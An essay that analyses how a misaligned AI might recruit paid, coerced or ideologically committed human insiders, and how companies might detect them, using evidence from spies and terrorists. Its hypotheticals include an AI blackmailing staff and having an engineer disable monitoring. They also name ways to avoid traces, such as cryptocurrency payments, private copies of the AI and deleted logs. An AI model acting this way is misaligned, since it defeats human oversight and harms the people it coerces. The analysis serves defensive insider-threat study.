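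Suppose the company gives 8 units to anyone who reports an approach from an AI. The engineer who wants only money expects to gain 2 units from the AI's original offer, after allowing for the effort, and so reports it. To compete, the AI would have to raise the bonus to 40, which is all that success is worth to it. The strong believer expects to gain 12.5 units without any bonus, so 8 units from the company are not enough, though 13 would be if the AI could not pay. In this model, conviction raises the reward the company must offer, but a large enough reward can still work. The model leaves out people who hold the AI's freedom sacred.

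The way hospitals pay their managers gives the model some support. Besley and Ghatak cite research showing that for-profit hospitals use performance bonuses significantly more than non-profit ones do. One would expect this if non-profits attract managers who care about patients, though the two kinds of hospital also differ in other ways.

A bigger difficulty for an AI is that the principal in the model knows how much each agent cares, while in practice people can pretend. *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release*, a commentary that draws on interviews with former terrorists, reports that some had feigned belief to get friendship, notoriety, money or excitement. An engineer or an investigator could do the same with an AI. An AI that had read years of someone's private messages might be harder to fool than a terrorist recruiter, but nobody has tested this.

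### Recruiting by belief and by loot

Rebel leaders have the same difficulty in telling believers from pretenders. *Inside Rebellion* (Weinstein, 2006) distinguishes "investors", who are dedicated to the cause and make sacrifices now for rewards later, from "consumers", who want short-term gains. Recruits know which kind they are, but leaders do not. Poverty helps a group screen out some consumers, since few will join if joining is dangerous and there is nothing to loot. A group with diamonds or a foreign sponsor can pay its recruits, but then it attracts people who want the pay. Weinstein's earlier article, *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, describes such groups as flooded with opportunists who have little commitment to long-term goals.

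By analogy, an AI with stolen millions might have less reliable helpers than one with no money, because it could not tell which helpers had come for the money.

Weinstein interviewed nearly 200 combatants and civilians in three countries. A Ugandan villager recalled that the rebels in 1981 were disciplined, let villagers elect councils and punished fighters whom the councils reported. In a Mozambican village, the rebels who arrived in 1979 robbed families, abducted boys and beat husbands who would not leave their wives at the rebel base. Weinstein mainly wanted to explain why rebels treat civilians so differently, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about loyalty. The Ugandan rebels also relied on threats as well as sympathy, telling the villager's father that they would kill him and his children if he reported them.

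Money does not always attract the wrong people. The economist Chris Blattman quotes research by Paul Staniland on armed groups in Kashmir, which found that groups built on strong existing ties could absorb large sums without losing discipline, while groups with weak ties fell into internal conflict. Strangers whom an AI recruited one at a time over the internet would resemble the groups with weak ties.

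The most direct test of whether believers stay comes from Colombia. Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues analysed a survey of 582 former left-wing guerrillas in *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (2015). Of these, 506 had surrendered individually to the government, 27 had defected to the right-wing paramilitaries fighting the guerrillas, and the army had captured 49. The researchers assumed that the captured fighters were typical of those who stayed, and compared the others with them.

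About 14% of the fighters said they had joined mainly for ideology and 17% out of economic need. Those who had joined for ideology were nearly 85% less likely than other fighters to have switched sides, while those who had joined out of economic need were 3.8 times as likely as others to have switched. The gap seems to have been wider among fighters who felt heavily besieged by the army, with believers less likely to switch and the economically motivated more likely to.

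These results support the premise that believers stay loyal, but in the same survey believers were not reliably less likely than others to surrender to the government, which offered benefits, usually in exchange for information. So conviction may have kept people from fighting for the enemy but not from quitting the war or informing. This evidence is weak, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 49 captured fighters for comparison. All of the fighters also explained their motives years later, although Oppenheim and colleagues point out that many freely admitted joining for money.

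### Tests of loyalty

Armed groups can also screen their members by demanding sacrifices. A single defector can endanger an entire illegal organisation, and Berman and Laitin (2008) argue in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* that this explains why some of the deadliest groups were also strict religious communities that ran schools, clinics and welfare services. These communities ask members to give up things outsiders enjoy, such as certain clothes, foods or careers. Members are less tempted to betray the group because people with good prospects elsewhere tend not to join, and those who do join come to depend on it for help they cannot get from the state.

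Berman and Laitin conclude that the main obstacle to suicide attacks is the danger that someone other than the attacker will defect, rather than a shortage of volunteers. They compared three groups with very similar beliefs about holy war. Hamas and Hezbollah, which provided local services, carried out deadlier suicide attacks than Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which did not. If belief alone made people reliable, the three should have been about equally effective. But the researchers measured deaths rather than defections, and three groups is a very small sample.

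An AI would find it hard to copy this method. It could ask for a sacrifice, such as having an engineer share a harmless but confidential file, before trusting them with anything important. But each test would give the company another chance to notice, and an investigator could pass the test with the company's permission. The engineer would also still get their salary, health insurance and friends from somewhere other than the AI, so much of what kept the members of Hamas loyal would be missing.

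An AI's helpers would often lack comrades too. Atran, Sheikh and Gómez (2014), in *For Cause and Comrade*, surveyed 260 people in the two Moroccan neighbourhoods mentioned earlier, where militants had recruited. They asked how willing people were to die, lose their job, go to jail, use violence or let their children suffer to defend the full imposition of Islamic law. In the Casablanca neighbourhood, people who held Islamic law sacred and had also fused with a close group of friends were, on average, more willing than unwilling, while people with only one of these attachments were not. In the other neighbourhood, in Tetuan, so many people gave the most extreme answers that the researchers had difficulty measuring any difference between the groups.

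Only 20 of the people in Casablanca had both attachments, and they were answering questions rather than facing prison. Still, most evidence for the loyalty of believers comes from people who had comrades, so a helper whose only contact was an AI might be less steadfast than a guerrilla who believed just as strongly. It is an open question whether a person can feel toward an AI what soldiers feel toward each other.

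### Loyalty without obedience

An AI would want helpers to follow its instructions, but people with strong convictions often have their own ideas about what to do. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro documents zealous members of terrorist groups who disobeyed orders, used more violence than their leaders wanted and quarrelled over money and doctrine. Leaders could supervise them more closely, but only through messages and records that the authorities might find.

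Suppose the AI asks the committed engineer to leave the monitoring off for one night so that it can make a small change unnoticed. The engineer, who believes the AI is a captive, thinks this is too timid and copies its files to an outside server. This sets off an alarm and ruins the plan, even though the engineer was completely loyal to the cause. A paid helper would have had no reason to do more than the job required.

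An unreliable helper is not necessarily safer for the company, because a believer who improvises can do more damage than the AI intended, or do it sooner. If the alarm had not gone off, the engineer would have released a system that had not asked to leave that night.

Besley and Ghatak's model allows for such disagreements. Its agents care less about a project when the principal's version of the mission differs slightly from their own, as when a teacher disagrees with a school's curriculum. The principal can move the mission toward what the agent wants, and in one example the best choice is halfway between their views. Compromising in this way lowers the agent's bonus and raises the agent's effort. An AI could likewise change its plans to please its helpers, or pretend to. But pleasing several helpers would be harder if one wanted AI systems to have legal rights, another wanted them to govern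 and a third wanted this particular system left alone.

Shared missions also make plans harder to change. Besley and Ghatak show that organisations whose members share a mission resist new ones, and that "mission drift" demotivates staff. Someone the AI pays will probably accept a new plan for the same pay, but a believer who signed up to prevent the AI's deletion may refuse to help it acquire weapons, even if it now considers them necessary for its survival.

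Guerrillas in Colombia may have reacted this way when their units betrayed the cause. Their groups claimed to defend the peasants, but 6.5% of the former fighters said their unit had taken goods from peasants by force. Oppenheim and colleagues found that believers in such units were much more likely to surrender or switch sides. Fighters who had joined out of economic need were more likely to stay, presumably because they shared in the loot. The researchers suggest that believers who felt they had sacrificed for nothing wanted to punish their former comrades.

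This finding is based on very few people. Believers made up about 80 of the 582, and if they were as likely as anyone else to have served in a unit that robbed peasants, only about five had. The estimated effects are implausibly large, with some relative risks in the tens of thousands, which often happens when a statistical model is fitted to almost no cases. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, though its direction is believable.

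### The believer who learns that the AI lied

How a committed helper would react to a betrayal depends on what they are loyal to, which might be this AI, AI systems in general, or an idea of what this AI wants. Suppose the AI has told the committed engineer that it would never hurt anyone, and the engineer then discovers that it has been blackmailing a colleague over an old affair.

If the engineer is loyal to an idea of what the AI wants, the discovery could end that loyalty. The believer in the earlier calculations valued the AI's freedom at $2 million, thought that helping had a 50% chance of achieving it, and faced an expected punishment of $300,000. Suppose that the $2 million applies only if the AI is as gentle as it claims, and that freeing a ruthless AI would be as bad as losing $1 million. Before subtracting the punishment, an engineer who is certain that the AI is gentle expects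 to gain $1 million by helping. One who is 60% sure expects to gain $400,000 and still helps. At 50%, the expected gain is $250,000, which is less than the expected punishment, so the engineer stops even though the company has made no new threat or offer.

An engineer who believes all AI systems deserve freedom has less reason to change their mind, just as few people think a prisoner who lies to the guards loses the right to a fair trial. This engineer might forgive the blackmail as desperation, or abandon this system and help another one. Someone attached to this particular AI might feel the betrayal most sharply, but people also forgive those they love, and the AI would have many chances to apologise.

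A famous study seemed to show that believers cling more tightly to their beliefs after events prove them wrong. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group undercover. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that after the saucers failed to arrive, committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before.

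Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with the researchers' notes, which had recently become available, and concluded that the book's central claims were false. The group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed, and it broke up soon afterwards. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a physical rescue. The researchers had also influenced the group. Martin's followers regarded one of them, Riecken, as a spiritual authority, and he encouraged this. On the night of the failure, he walked out, professed doubts and then came back declaring that his faith had returned. Martin wrote her message explaining that the group's goodness had prevented the flood only after he came back. The book treats that message as a sign of resilient belief.

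The study is therefore poor evidence that exposing an AI's lies would make its helpers more devoted. Kelly also cites research on a Baha'i group whose failed prediction of an apocalypse reduced its size, conviction and enthusiasm.

But some members of Martin's group kept believing in alien contact. Martin went on channelling messages from extraterrestrials for decades and attracted new followers. Charles and Lillian Laughead, the group's most important members after Martin, also remained believers. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. Kelly's inference that they dropped the prophecy rests partly on their not promoting it later. They seem to have given up one prediction but kept the worldview behind it. A committed helper might similarly stop trusting one AI but remain convinced that AI systems deserve to be free.

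### Why people leave, and why they return

Better evidence on disillusionment comes from people who left terrorist groups. *Why they leave* (Altier, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) analysed 87 autobiographies by former members. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of the research, *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, the books appeared between 1912 and 2011 and describe 170 occasions on which someone stopped taking part. The researchers separated "push" factors (bad experiences inside the group) from "pull" factors (attractions outside it, such as a job, a marriage, money or an amnesty).

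Push factors mattered more. People left because they were disillusioned with the group's strategy or actions, had fallen out with its leaders or other members, disliked their daily tasks or were burnt out. Loss of faith in the ideology played a role in only 29% of decisions to leave. Someone who helps an AI out of conviction might therefore stop while still believing in the cause, because the work is tedious, they can't get along with another helper, or months of secrecy have worn them out.

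The autobiographies also partly support the idea that believers are harder to tempt away, since people who were less committed when they left were more likely to mention pull factors. But Peace Science Digest notes that the effect could run the other way, with a new job or relationship weakening someone's commitment before they left. Fear of violence was among the least common reasons for leaving. Fear may have little effect on committed people, or few of them may want to admit to it in a book. People who write memoirs are also unusual, because they tend to have had long or dramatic careers and to be good at explaining themselves.

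Some of those who leave go back. *Returning to the Fight* (2020), a later study by three of the same researchers, found that radical beliefs and ties to people still involved in terrorism made a return more likely. After accounting for beliefs and ties, it found that marriage, children and a job did not usually prevent a return, at least in the short term. People became less likely to return as they got older. The rate of return in this sample was relatively high except where an entire group had chosen to disarm, whereas the reoffending rates described earlier were low.

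A helper who leaves over a quarrel may therefore return. An engineer who stopped helping an AI because of its methods, but still believed it was a captive, might help again if it apologised or a fellow helper got in touch. Paid helpers could also return, but they would need to be paid again.

### Bought, frightened, disillusioned or turned

The table compares the three kinds of helper on four ways an AI could lose them. The entries are inferences from the research on rebels, terrorists and spies.

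| What might end the help | Paid helper | Coerced helper | Committed helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better offer | Effective if it beats what the AI pays | Effective if it removes the threat | Often ineffective, and possibly insulting |
| Fear of punishment | Effective if it outweighs the pay | Competes with fear of the AI | Less effective, unless it threatens the cause or the helper's family |
| Disillusionment | Matters mainly if the AI fails to pay | Matters little, since there was no trust to lose | The most likely reason to stop |
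| A request to inform on the AI | Likely to accept for money or leniency | Likely to accept in return for protection | Likely to refuse while the belief lasts |

On this evidence, committed helpers are loyal only in the sense that they are less likely than paid helpers to switch sides for a better offer. But an AI could lose a believer through conduct that would not matter to a paid helper. It would have to avoid lying to its believers, or at least avoid being caught, and it might have little control over what they learned from each other or from the company.

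Paid helpers' weaknesses are easier to predict. An AI that knew what an engineer wanted could estimate how large a reward the company would need to offer, and pay more. It could also limit the damage by telling the engineer only what the job required. Believers are likely to want to know what they are working for, so the AI might have to tell them more.

A disillusioned believer could therefore be a valuable informant. They may know the AI's aims and the names of other helpers, and might come forward without any reward, out of anger, if they felt the AI had made them complicit in something wrong. Believers may also confess for other reasons. Of the atomic spies, Klaus Fuchs confessed after his outlook changed, and David Greenglass did so largely for his family's sake.

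Many disillusioned believers, however, would probably stop helping without informing on the AI. Informing might lead to the deletion of an AI they still thought deserved freedom, and would expose friends who had trusted them. They would also be admitting to a crime. A paid or coerced helper would be too, but a promise of leniency would solve most of that problem. Leniency might not be enough for someone who had lost faith in the plan but not in the cause, unless the company could also say what would happen to the AI.

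## How well committed helpers keep secrets, and how they are found

A company might learn that somebody is helping an AI from a disillusioned helper who comes forward, from a friend the helper confided in, or from a strange payment or a gap in its records. A committed helper would therefore be harder to catch if they told nobody (secrecy) and left few other traces (detectability). An engineer who takes $50,000 from an AI may tell nobody but still have to explain how they could afford a new car. One who acts from conviction has no money to explain, but may have spent a year telling colleagues that the company is holding the AI captive.

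### What each motive leaves behind

Some traces come from the act. For example, switching off a monitoring program leaves the same gap in the records whatever the helper's motive. Other traces come from the motive, and the table lists those that seem most likely, judging by what spies have left behind.

| Helper | Likely traces | How the helper or the AI might avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Money with no obvious source, debts suddenly repaid, messages about payment, contact with a paymaster | Pay in cryptocurrency, or wait until the helper has left the job |
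| Coerced | Threatening messages, anxiety or absence from work, an old secret that other people may also know | Threaten by voice, and ask for only one favour |
| Committed | Stated beliefs, friendships with people who share them | Say nothing at work and stay away from other believers |

Unexplained money is a less common sign of spying than its reputation suggests. Of the 84 spies in Herbig and Wiskoff's data whose only or main motive was money, about half spent it in ways that seemed beyond their means. Six bought homes, 14 bought vehicles, and 20 spent lavishly enough in other ways for people to notice. In the later set of 209 spies, Herbig found reports of unexplained wealth for 44, or 21%, though many of the others had received no money. The most common payment in the earlier data was between $10,000 and $100,000. A well-paid engineer could probably receive that much without changing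 how they lived.

Stress is a poor sign of blackmail because it has many other causes. Herbig recorded marital problems for 20 of the 209 spies in the six months before they began spying, and recorded the recent death of a relative or close friend for seven. Coercion, as noted earlier, was rare.

### Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes

The CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years, from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994, and received up to $2.5 million. The Defense Intelligence Agency analyst Ana Montes worked for Cuba out of conviction for more than 16 years and said she would have refused any offer of pay. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, and the FBI arrested her in September 2001, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005).

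Ames spent his money openly. The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in 1994 that he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house and bought a Jaguar. He explained the money by saying that his wife's family was rich. A colleague reported his new wealth in 1989, but the inquiry moved slowly. In 1992 investigators found that the dates of his bank deposits matched those of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

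Montes had no such money to hide. She owned one modest flat, and neighbours knew her as quiet and frugal. She told her handlers that she would not take classified documents out of the building. Instead, she memorised what she read and wrote it down later, so the guards who searched bags at the door had nothing to find. Because she assumed that the agency could monitor her computer, she looked up only subjects she could justify as part of her job. She also passed a polygraph test. In 1992 she used a privacy law to request her own security file, then photographed the investigators' reports and passed them to the Cubans.

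Her beliefs were easier to see. As a graduate student, she openly criticised American policy in Central America, and one official suggested that this made her disloyal. When an investigator raised this in 1986, she replied that a citizen had the right to disagree with the government. In 1996 a DIA colleague reported concerns about her, but a security review found too little to justify an investigation. Intel Today's *Spy Quotes* (2020) describes how a security officer filed away his interview with her and remembered it four years later, when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. The FBI then followed her and secretly searched her home. Spyscape's *Ana Montes* quotes a view that the only evidence certain to stand up in court was her ciphers and some material she had failed to destroy on her laptop.

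The two investigations had several things in common, even though one spy acted out of greed and the other out of ideology. In both, the authorities had reason to think there was a spy before they knew who it was. The CIA had lost a string of Soviet sources, and the FBI had its lead about a Cuban agent. The bank deposits and the old interview then helped investigators pick out one person from those with the right access. In both cases, a colleague had raised concerns years earlier.

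Two cases cannot show that believers generally last longer, and Ames and Montes also differed in their discipline, their jobs and the foreign service that handled them. John Walker, who spied mainly for money, lasted about 17 years, slightly longer than Montes, until his former wife turned him in. Larry Wu-tai Chin, a CIA employee who spied for China for 33 years, seems to have begun as an idealist and continued for the money, which he invested in property. The dates are also uncertain. Herbig lists Montes as starting in 1980, but the inspector general's date is probably better because that review drew on more than 40 transcripts of her debriefings.

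### How long American spies have lasted

Larger samples are somewhat more informative. Of Herbig's 209 spies, the authorities intercepted 54, about a quarter, before they could pass anything on. Another 38 lasted less than a year, 61 between one and five years, and 56, also about a quarter, longer than that.

The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 26% in the 1980s and 18% since 1990. Herbig calls this a heartening trend for counterespionage, but part of the decline may not be real. The data end in 2015, so someone who began spying in 2012 could not have reached five years, and anyone not yet caught would be missing from the data.

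Neither study breaks down the length of spying by motive, which would best test the claim about believers. Herbig and Wiskoff instead break it down by sex, age, decade, employer and method of recruitment. The nearest substitute is their count of interceptions. Among spies with a single motive, the authorities intercepted 21 of the 47 who acted for money (45%), but only one of the 13 with divided loyalties (8%).

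Most of that gap may have little to do with motive. The 39 people in this study whom the authorities intercepted were all men, with a median age of 24. Most were in the armed forces, and three-quarters made their attempt in the 1980s. Some had almost no idea how to sell a secret. For example, Michael Tobias, a sailor, telephoned the US Secret Service and offered to sell back the code cards he had stolen.

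The authorities intercepted 37% of military spies and 16% of civilian ones. Divided loyalties were at least part of the motive for 33 spies, 27 of them civilians. If motive made no difference, roughly six or seven of the 33 would have been intercepted at these rates, but only two were. This suggests that motive, or something that goes with it, did matter. However, the numbers are small, and divided loyalties usually meant attachment to another country rather than belief in an ideology.

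Herbig and Wiskoff also compared spies who acted alone with those who had accomplices. The percentages below are shares of each column.

| How long they lasted | Alone (86 people) | In pairs (39 people) | In groups of three or more (25 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything on | 27 (31%) | 7 (18%) | 5 (20%) |
| Less than 1 year | 23 (27%) | 6 (15%) | 1 (4%) |
| 1 to 5 years | 20 (23%) | 19 (49%) | 10 (40%) |
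| 5 years or more | 16 (19%) | 7 (18%) | 9 (36%) |

Groups survived longer even though every extra member was another person who could talk. Herbig and Wiskoff think this was because accomplices supported and advised each other. Another possible explanation is that a spy has to survive for a while before recruiting anyone. John Walker had been spying for about seven years when he brought in his best friend. If the FBI had caught him in his first month, he would have counted as a lone spy. The 25 people also belonged to only eight groups, and 11 of them came from two long-lived rings.

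Professional handlers seem to have made a bigger difference. The authorities intercepted 38% of the people who volunteered to spy, but only one of the 32 whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited. Volunteers often telephoned or walked into embassies that the FBI was watching. Intelligence services chose their recruits for their access and trained them.

### The spies who are missing from the figures

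Herbig and Wiskoff could not count spies whose cases were still secret, spies the government chose not to prosecute for fear of revealing more in court, or spies nobody had found. During the search that led to Montes, the DIA opened a second inquiry because it suspected Cuba had another agent in American intelligence, according to the Miami Herald's *Book reveals Pentagon searched for second Cuban spy*. An agent who escaped such an inquiry would not appear in any count.

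This matters most if one kind of spy is harder to catch. Suppose that 100 paid spies and 100 believers start on the same day and never quit voluntarily. Each year, the authorities catch 20% of the remaining paid spies and 5% of the remaining believers. On average, a paid spy works for five years before being caught, and a believer works for 20.

A researcher who studied everyone caught in the first ten years would find about 89 paid spies and 40 believers. Money would look more than twice as common a motive as belief, although the two were equally common. The paid spies caught would have lasted 3.8 years on average and the believers 5.1, so believers would seem to last about a third longer, when they actually last four times as long. The sample understates the difference because it leaves out the 60 believers who have not been caught.

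The bias could also run the other way. A change in American policy in the late 1970s, together with new laws, made the government more willing to prosecute spies in open court, which contributed to a threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s. Many of those cases involved young servicemen trying to make money. If the authorities dealt quietly with similar people in earlier decades, the older figures leave out some of the clumsiest paid spies and make paid spies look more skilful than they were. Nobody can correct for these gaps without knowing how many spies there were.

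### Whether believers talk

The best-known evidence that believers give themselves away comes from terrorism. Researchers call it leakage when someone tells others, directly or by hints, about an offence they intend to commit. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks, nearly all of them alone. In 82% of cases, other people knew about the grievance behind the plot, and in 79% they knew that the person was committed to an extremist ideology. In 64%, the offender had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism.

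If committed helpers behaved like these terrorists, most of them would be poor at keeping secrets. Many people who never help an AI may say that AI systems deserve to be free, so hearing a colleague say it gives a company almost nothing to act on. A remark that the monitoring will be off on Thursday night would reveal the plan, but more than a third of the terrorists did not tell family or friends what they intended.

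The researchers also reconstructed these cases afterwards from public sources such as news reports. After an attack, people remember remarks that had seemed unimportant, and journalists look for them. The study had no comparison group of people who offended for money, so it does not show that believers talk more than others do. Paid spies also confide in people, or at least fail to hide what they are doing from them. Herbig and Wiskoff name four spies whose wives turned them in, sometimes decades after the spying began.

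A terrorist also has reasons to talk that a spy does not. An attack is partly a message that the attacker may want people to understand, and once it is over, there is nothing left to conceal. Montes needed to keep her job as long as she could, and she trained herself not to voice her opinions at work. An engineer who means to help an AI for years would have the same reason to stay silent. One who plans a single dramatic act, such as releasing the system and then explaining why, might behave more like the terrorists.

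Contact with allies can expose believers even when they are careful at home. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on an American destroyer, began writing to a jihadist website in London around the time of the USS *Cole* bombing in October 2000, ordering videos and praising the attack. Investigators later searched the home of the website's founder and found a disk with the planned movements of a naval battle group that included Abujihaad's ship. His messages and orders had put his name in the records of the people they were investigating. The authorities arrested him in 2007, and a court convicted him the next year of passing on classified information.

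Talk is useful to an investigator only if somebody passes it on. In a 1994 poll that Herbig describes, half of Americans said they would immediately report a colleague who broke security rules, and half said they would first advise the colleague to stop. Very few people with security clearances actually reported such things, even though they have a duty to. In later discussion groups, employees said they would overcome their reluctance if the behaviour was serious and clearly related to security. By that standard, they might report a friend who asked to borrow a password, but they would not report a friend's opinion of AI rights.

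### Why screening for belief fails

Since belief is the main trace that a committed helper leaves, a company might be tempted to look for it directly. Suppose it has 10,000 staff, five of whom are committed helpers, and a test that catches 80% of helpers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test finds four of the five. It also flags 5% of the other 9,995 people, which is about 500. The chance that a flagged person is a helper is

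4 / (4 + 500) ≈ 0.8%

or about one in 126. The company would have to investigate some 500 innocent people to find four guilty ones, and would still miss the fifth. Before a flagged person was as likely to be guilty as innocent, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 2,500. No test of opinion is likely to be that accurate. The 5% is itself generous, because a test for sympathy would also pick up every employee who honestly held such views.

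Lists of warning signs have the same weakness. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies had shown at least one of the problems that American security officials look for, such as debt or heavy drinking. They concluded that these problems cannot predict spying on their own, because they are common among people with clearances and spying is rare. In *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage*, Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) found that spies and saboteurs often behaved in worrying ways before and during their crimes, and that employers often missed or ignored broken rules. But the researchers also called for better figures on how common such behaviour is among people who do no harm.

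The same test is much more useful once something has gone wrong. Suppose the company discovers that somebody switched off the monitoring, and that only 20 people could have done it. If one of them is a committed helper, the test has an 80% chance of flagging that person and will flag about one of the other 19. A flagged person is then almost as likely to be guilty as innocent. The authorities found Ames and Montes in roughly this way, starting with evidence that there was a spy and narrowing the list of suspects. Even then, an opinion would only be a reason to look more closely at what the person had done.

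Asking people about their beliefs can also teach them to hide those beliefs. After her arrest, Montes said she had realised early in her career, particularly after the 1986 interview, that she had to be more careful about what she said. The interview uncovered no crime and made the only visible sign of her motive harder to see. A committed helper who expected a test of opinion could prepare for it in the same way, while colleagues with nothing to hide might answer frankly and come under suspicion.

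Investigating employees for sympathizing with AI systems would also harm those who aren't secretly helping one. Such sympathy is lawful, and so is arguing that a company treats its AI systems badly. Montes was lying about her loyalty in 1986, but she was right that citizens may disagree with their government. If employees learned that such opinions led to an investigation, many would keep quiet, including some whose warnings the company needed to hear. An engineer who noticed a system behaving strangely might hesitate to describe it in terms that sounded sympathetic.

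### When the AI is the only contact

Investigators often catch spies through the people they deal with. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, broke off contact with the Russians in 1992, but his former handler later began working for the FBI and named him. The FBI delayed arresting Montes because it hoped to follow her to a meeting with her Cuban handler. It stopped waiting only because, after the September 2001 attacks, she was about to start work on American war plans.

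A helper whose only contact was an AI would have no handler who might defect, no meetings in restaurants and no fellow members for an informer to befriend. An AI could also provide much of the training that recruits get from an intelligence service. For example, it could have told Michael Tobias not to telephone the Secret Service. It might also make leakage less likely, because a helper who would otherwise have confided in a friend could confide in the AI instead. All of this is inference, since there are no documented cases to check it against.

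On the other hand, a human handler can meet an agent in a park and leave no record of what they said, whereas a conversation with an AI passes through computers that may store every word. If the AI runs on the company's own systems, the helper risks being overheard, like a volunteer spy who telephones a watched embassy. After an incident, investigators could search months of old conversations, which they could not do with Montes's lunches with her handlers. They might also be able to question the AI, or run a copy of it to see how it responds to the same messages.

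The records could expose more than one person. Spy agencies try to keep their agents from knowing about each other, so that one arrest does not lead to the next. But an AI that dealt with ten helpers through the same account might leave all ten conversations in one place.

But logs help only if they exist and somebody reads them. A helper could talk to a copy of the AI on a private computer, which investigators would need a reason to search. Montes similarly kept her secret material at home. The AI might use wording that looked like ordinary work. It might also delete the records if it had enough access, or ask the helper to delete them. The engineer in the original example was well placed to help, because the AI wanted the engineer to leave a monitoring program switched off.

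## People attached to AI systems today, and the limits of the comparison

Some people have already become attached to AI systems, and a few have made sacrifices because of it. Those sacrifices are a rough measure of how strong such attachment can be. Signing a petition takes a minute and losing a job can cost years of income, but a committed helper, like the hypothetical engineer who switches off the monitoring, would have to risk prison.

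### What people have given up so far

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it released a successor. Many users objected, some because they thought of the model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The campaign took its supporters some time and perhaps exposed them to some ridicule. It was lawful and worked for a while, so they had little reason to try anything riskier.

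Some online groups are devoted to chatbot personas, characters a chatbot takes on in long conversations. A reader commenting on *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay about how an AI might win human support, thought that such an AI would first approach people who already argue for AI personhood. The commenter distinguished devotees of a "spiralism demon" (spiralism is a nickname for one family of these beliefs) from people who just want a company to keep a copy of an old model. A company could satisfy the people who want an old model kept by storing it, but it is harder to see what would satisfy the devotees.

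Some writers go further and argue that AI should succeed humanity. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton saying "we should not resist succession", and reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes Dan Faggella's view that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro doubts that even a sizeable minority would accept this idea. Shapiro used to believe that AI would replace humanity but now asks by whose standard humans are unworthy of survival, so people can evidently give up such beliefs.

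All of this is lawful, and none of it is help to a misaligned AI.

The most that anyone lost in these examples was a job. In 2022, Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient and had published conversations with it. Google said that he had broken its rules on protecting product information. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) describes Michael Druggan, an employee of the AI company xAI, who posted in favour of AI succeeding humanity. Soon afterwards, he announced that he had lost his job because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Both men spoke openly, unlike a secret helper. They also may not have expected to lose their jobs, so these cases don't show that they were willing to.

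According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, because he thought AI companies were not acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. These people also acted from conviction, but they wanted to restrain AI, not free it. Coxon's resignation suggests that some technical staff will give up a good job for a belief, but it is not evidence that they would commit a crime for one.

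Hendrycks names nobody who has knowingly helped an AI act against its developers. The essay warns about insiders who might do this, so a known case would have been an obvious example. But a successful helper would keep the help secret, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has done it.

### Utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the influence of utilitarianism at AI companies an "insider threat". Utilitarians think people should bring about as much wellbeing as possible and count everyone's wellbeing equally. If AI systems can be happy and could vastly outnumber humans, a utilitarian might accept some risk of human extinction for a future full of happy AIs.

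Hendrycks distinguishes this utilitarian view from accelerationism, a term he uses to mean the view that evolution tends toward greater intelligence and that superhuman AIs are therefore humanity's rightful heirs. Utilitarianism worries him more because it seems more common among the leaders of AI companies. It also sounds compassionate, so employees can argue for it openly without causing a scandal.

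The essay cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because AI will be morally superior. These are one person's estimates, but if they were right and the groups did not overlap, a company with 10,000 employees would have about 1,500 people with such views. Even if five of them were secretly helping an AI, they would be only one in 300 of that group.

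Hendrycks also describes a scenario in which the public votes to limit the power of AI systems and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians at an AI company might believe this decision would lock in a much worse future, and that belief might tempt them to release AI systems capable of taking control. Anyone who did so would be a committed helper, or would have started the takeover themselves.

The essay's evidence for this step is what people have written. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by one person, not with democracy. Hendrycks also allows that perhaps none of the company staff named in the essay favour human extinction.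 The argument is therefore about what people with certain values might do in a dilemma nobody has yet faced.

Even if Hendrycks is right about what these people believe, utilitarians might be easier to deter than other believers. They care about results, so making an AI's plan unlikely to succeed removes most of their reason to help it. In theory, they also have no sacred values, because they would trade any good for enough of another. Real people are rarely that consistent, though, and a utilitarian who thought the whole future was at stake might act on even a small chance of success.

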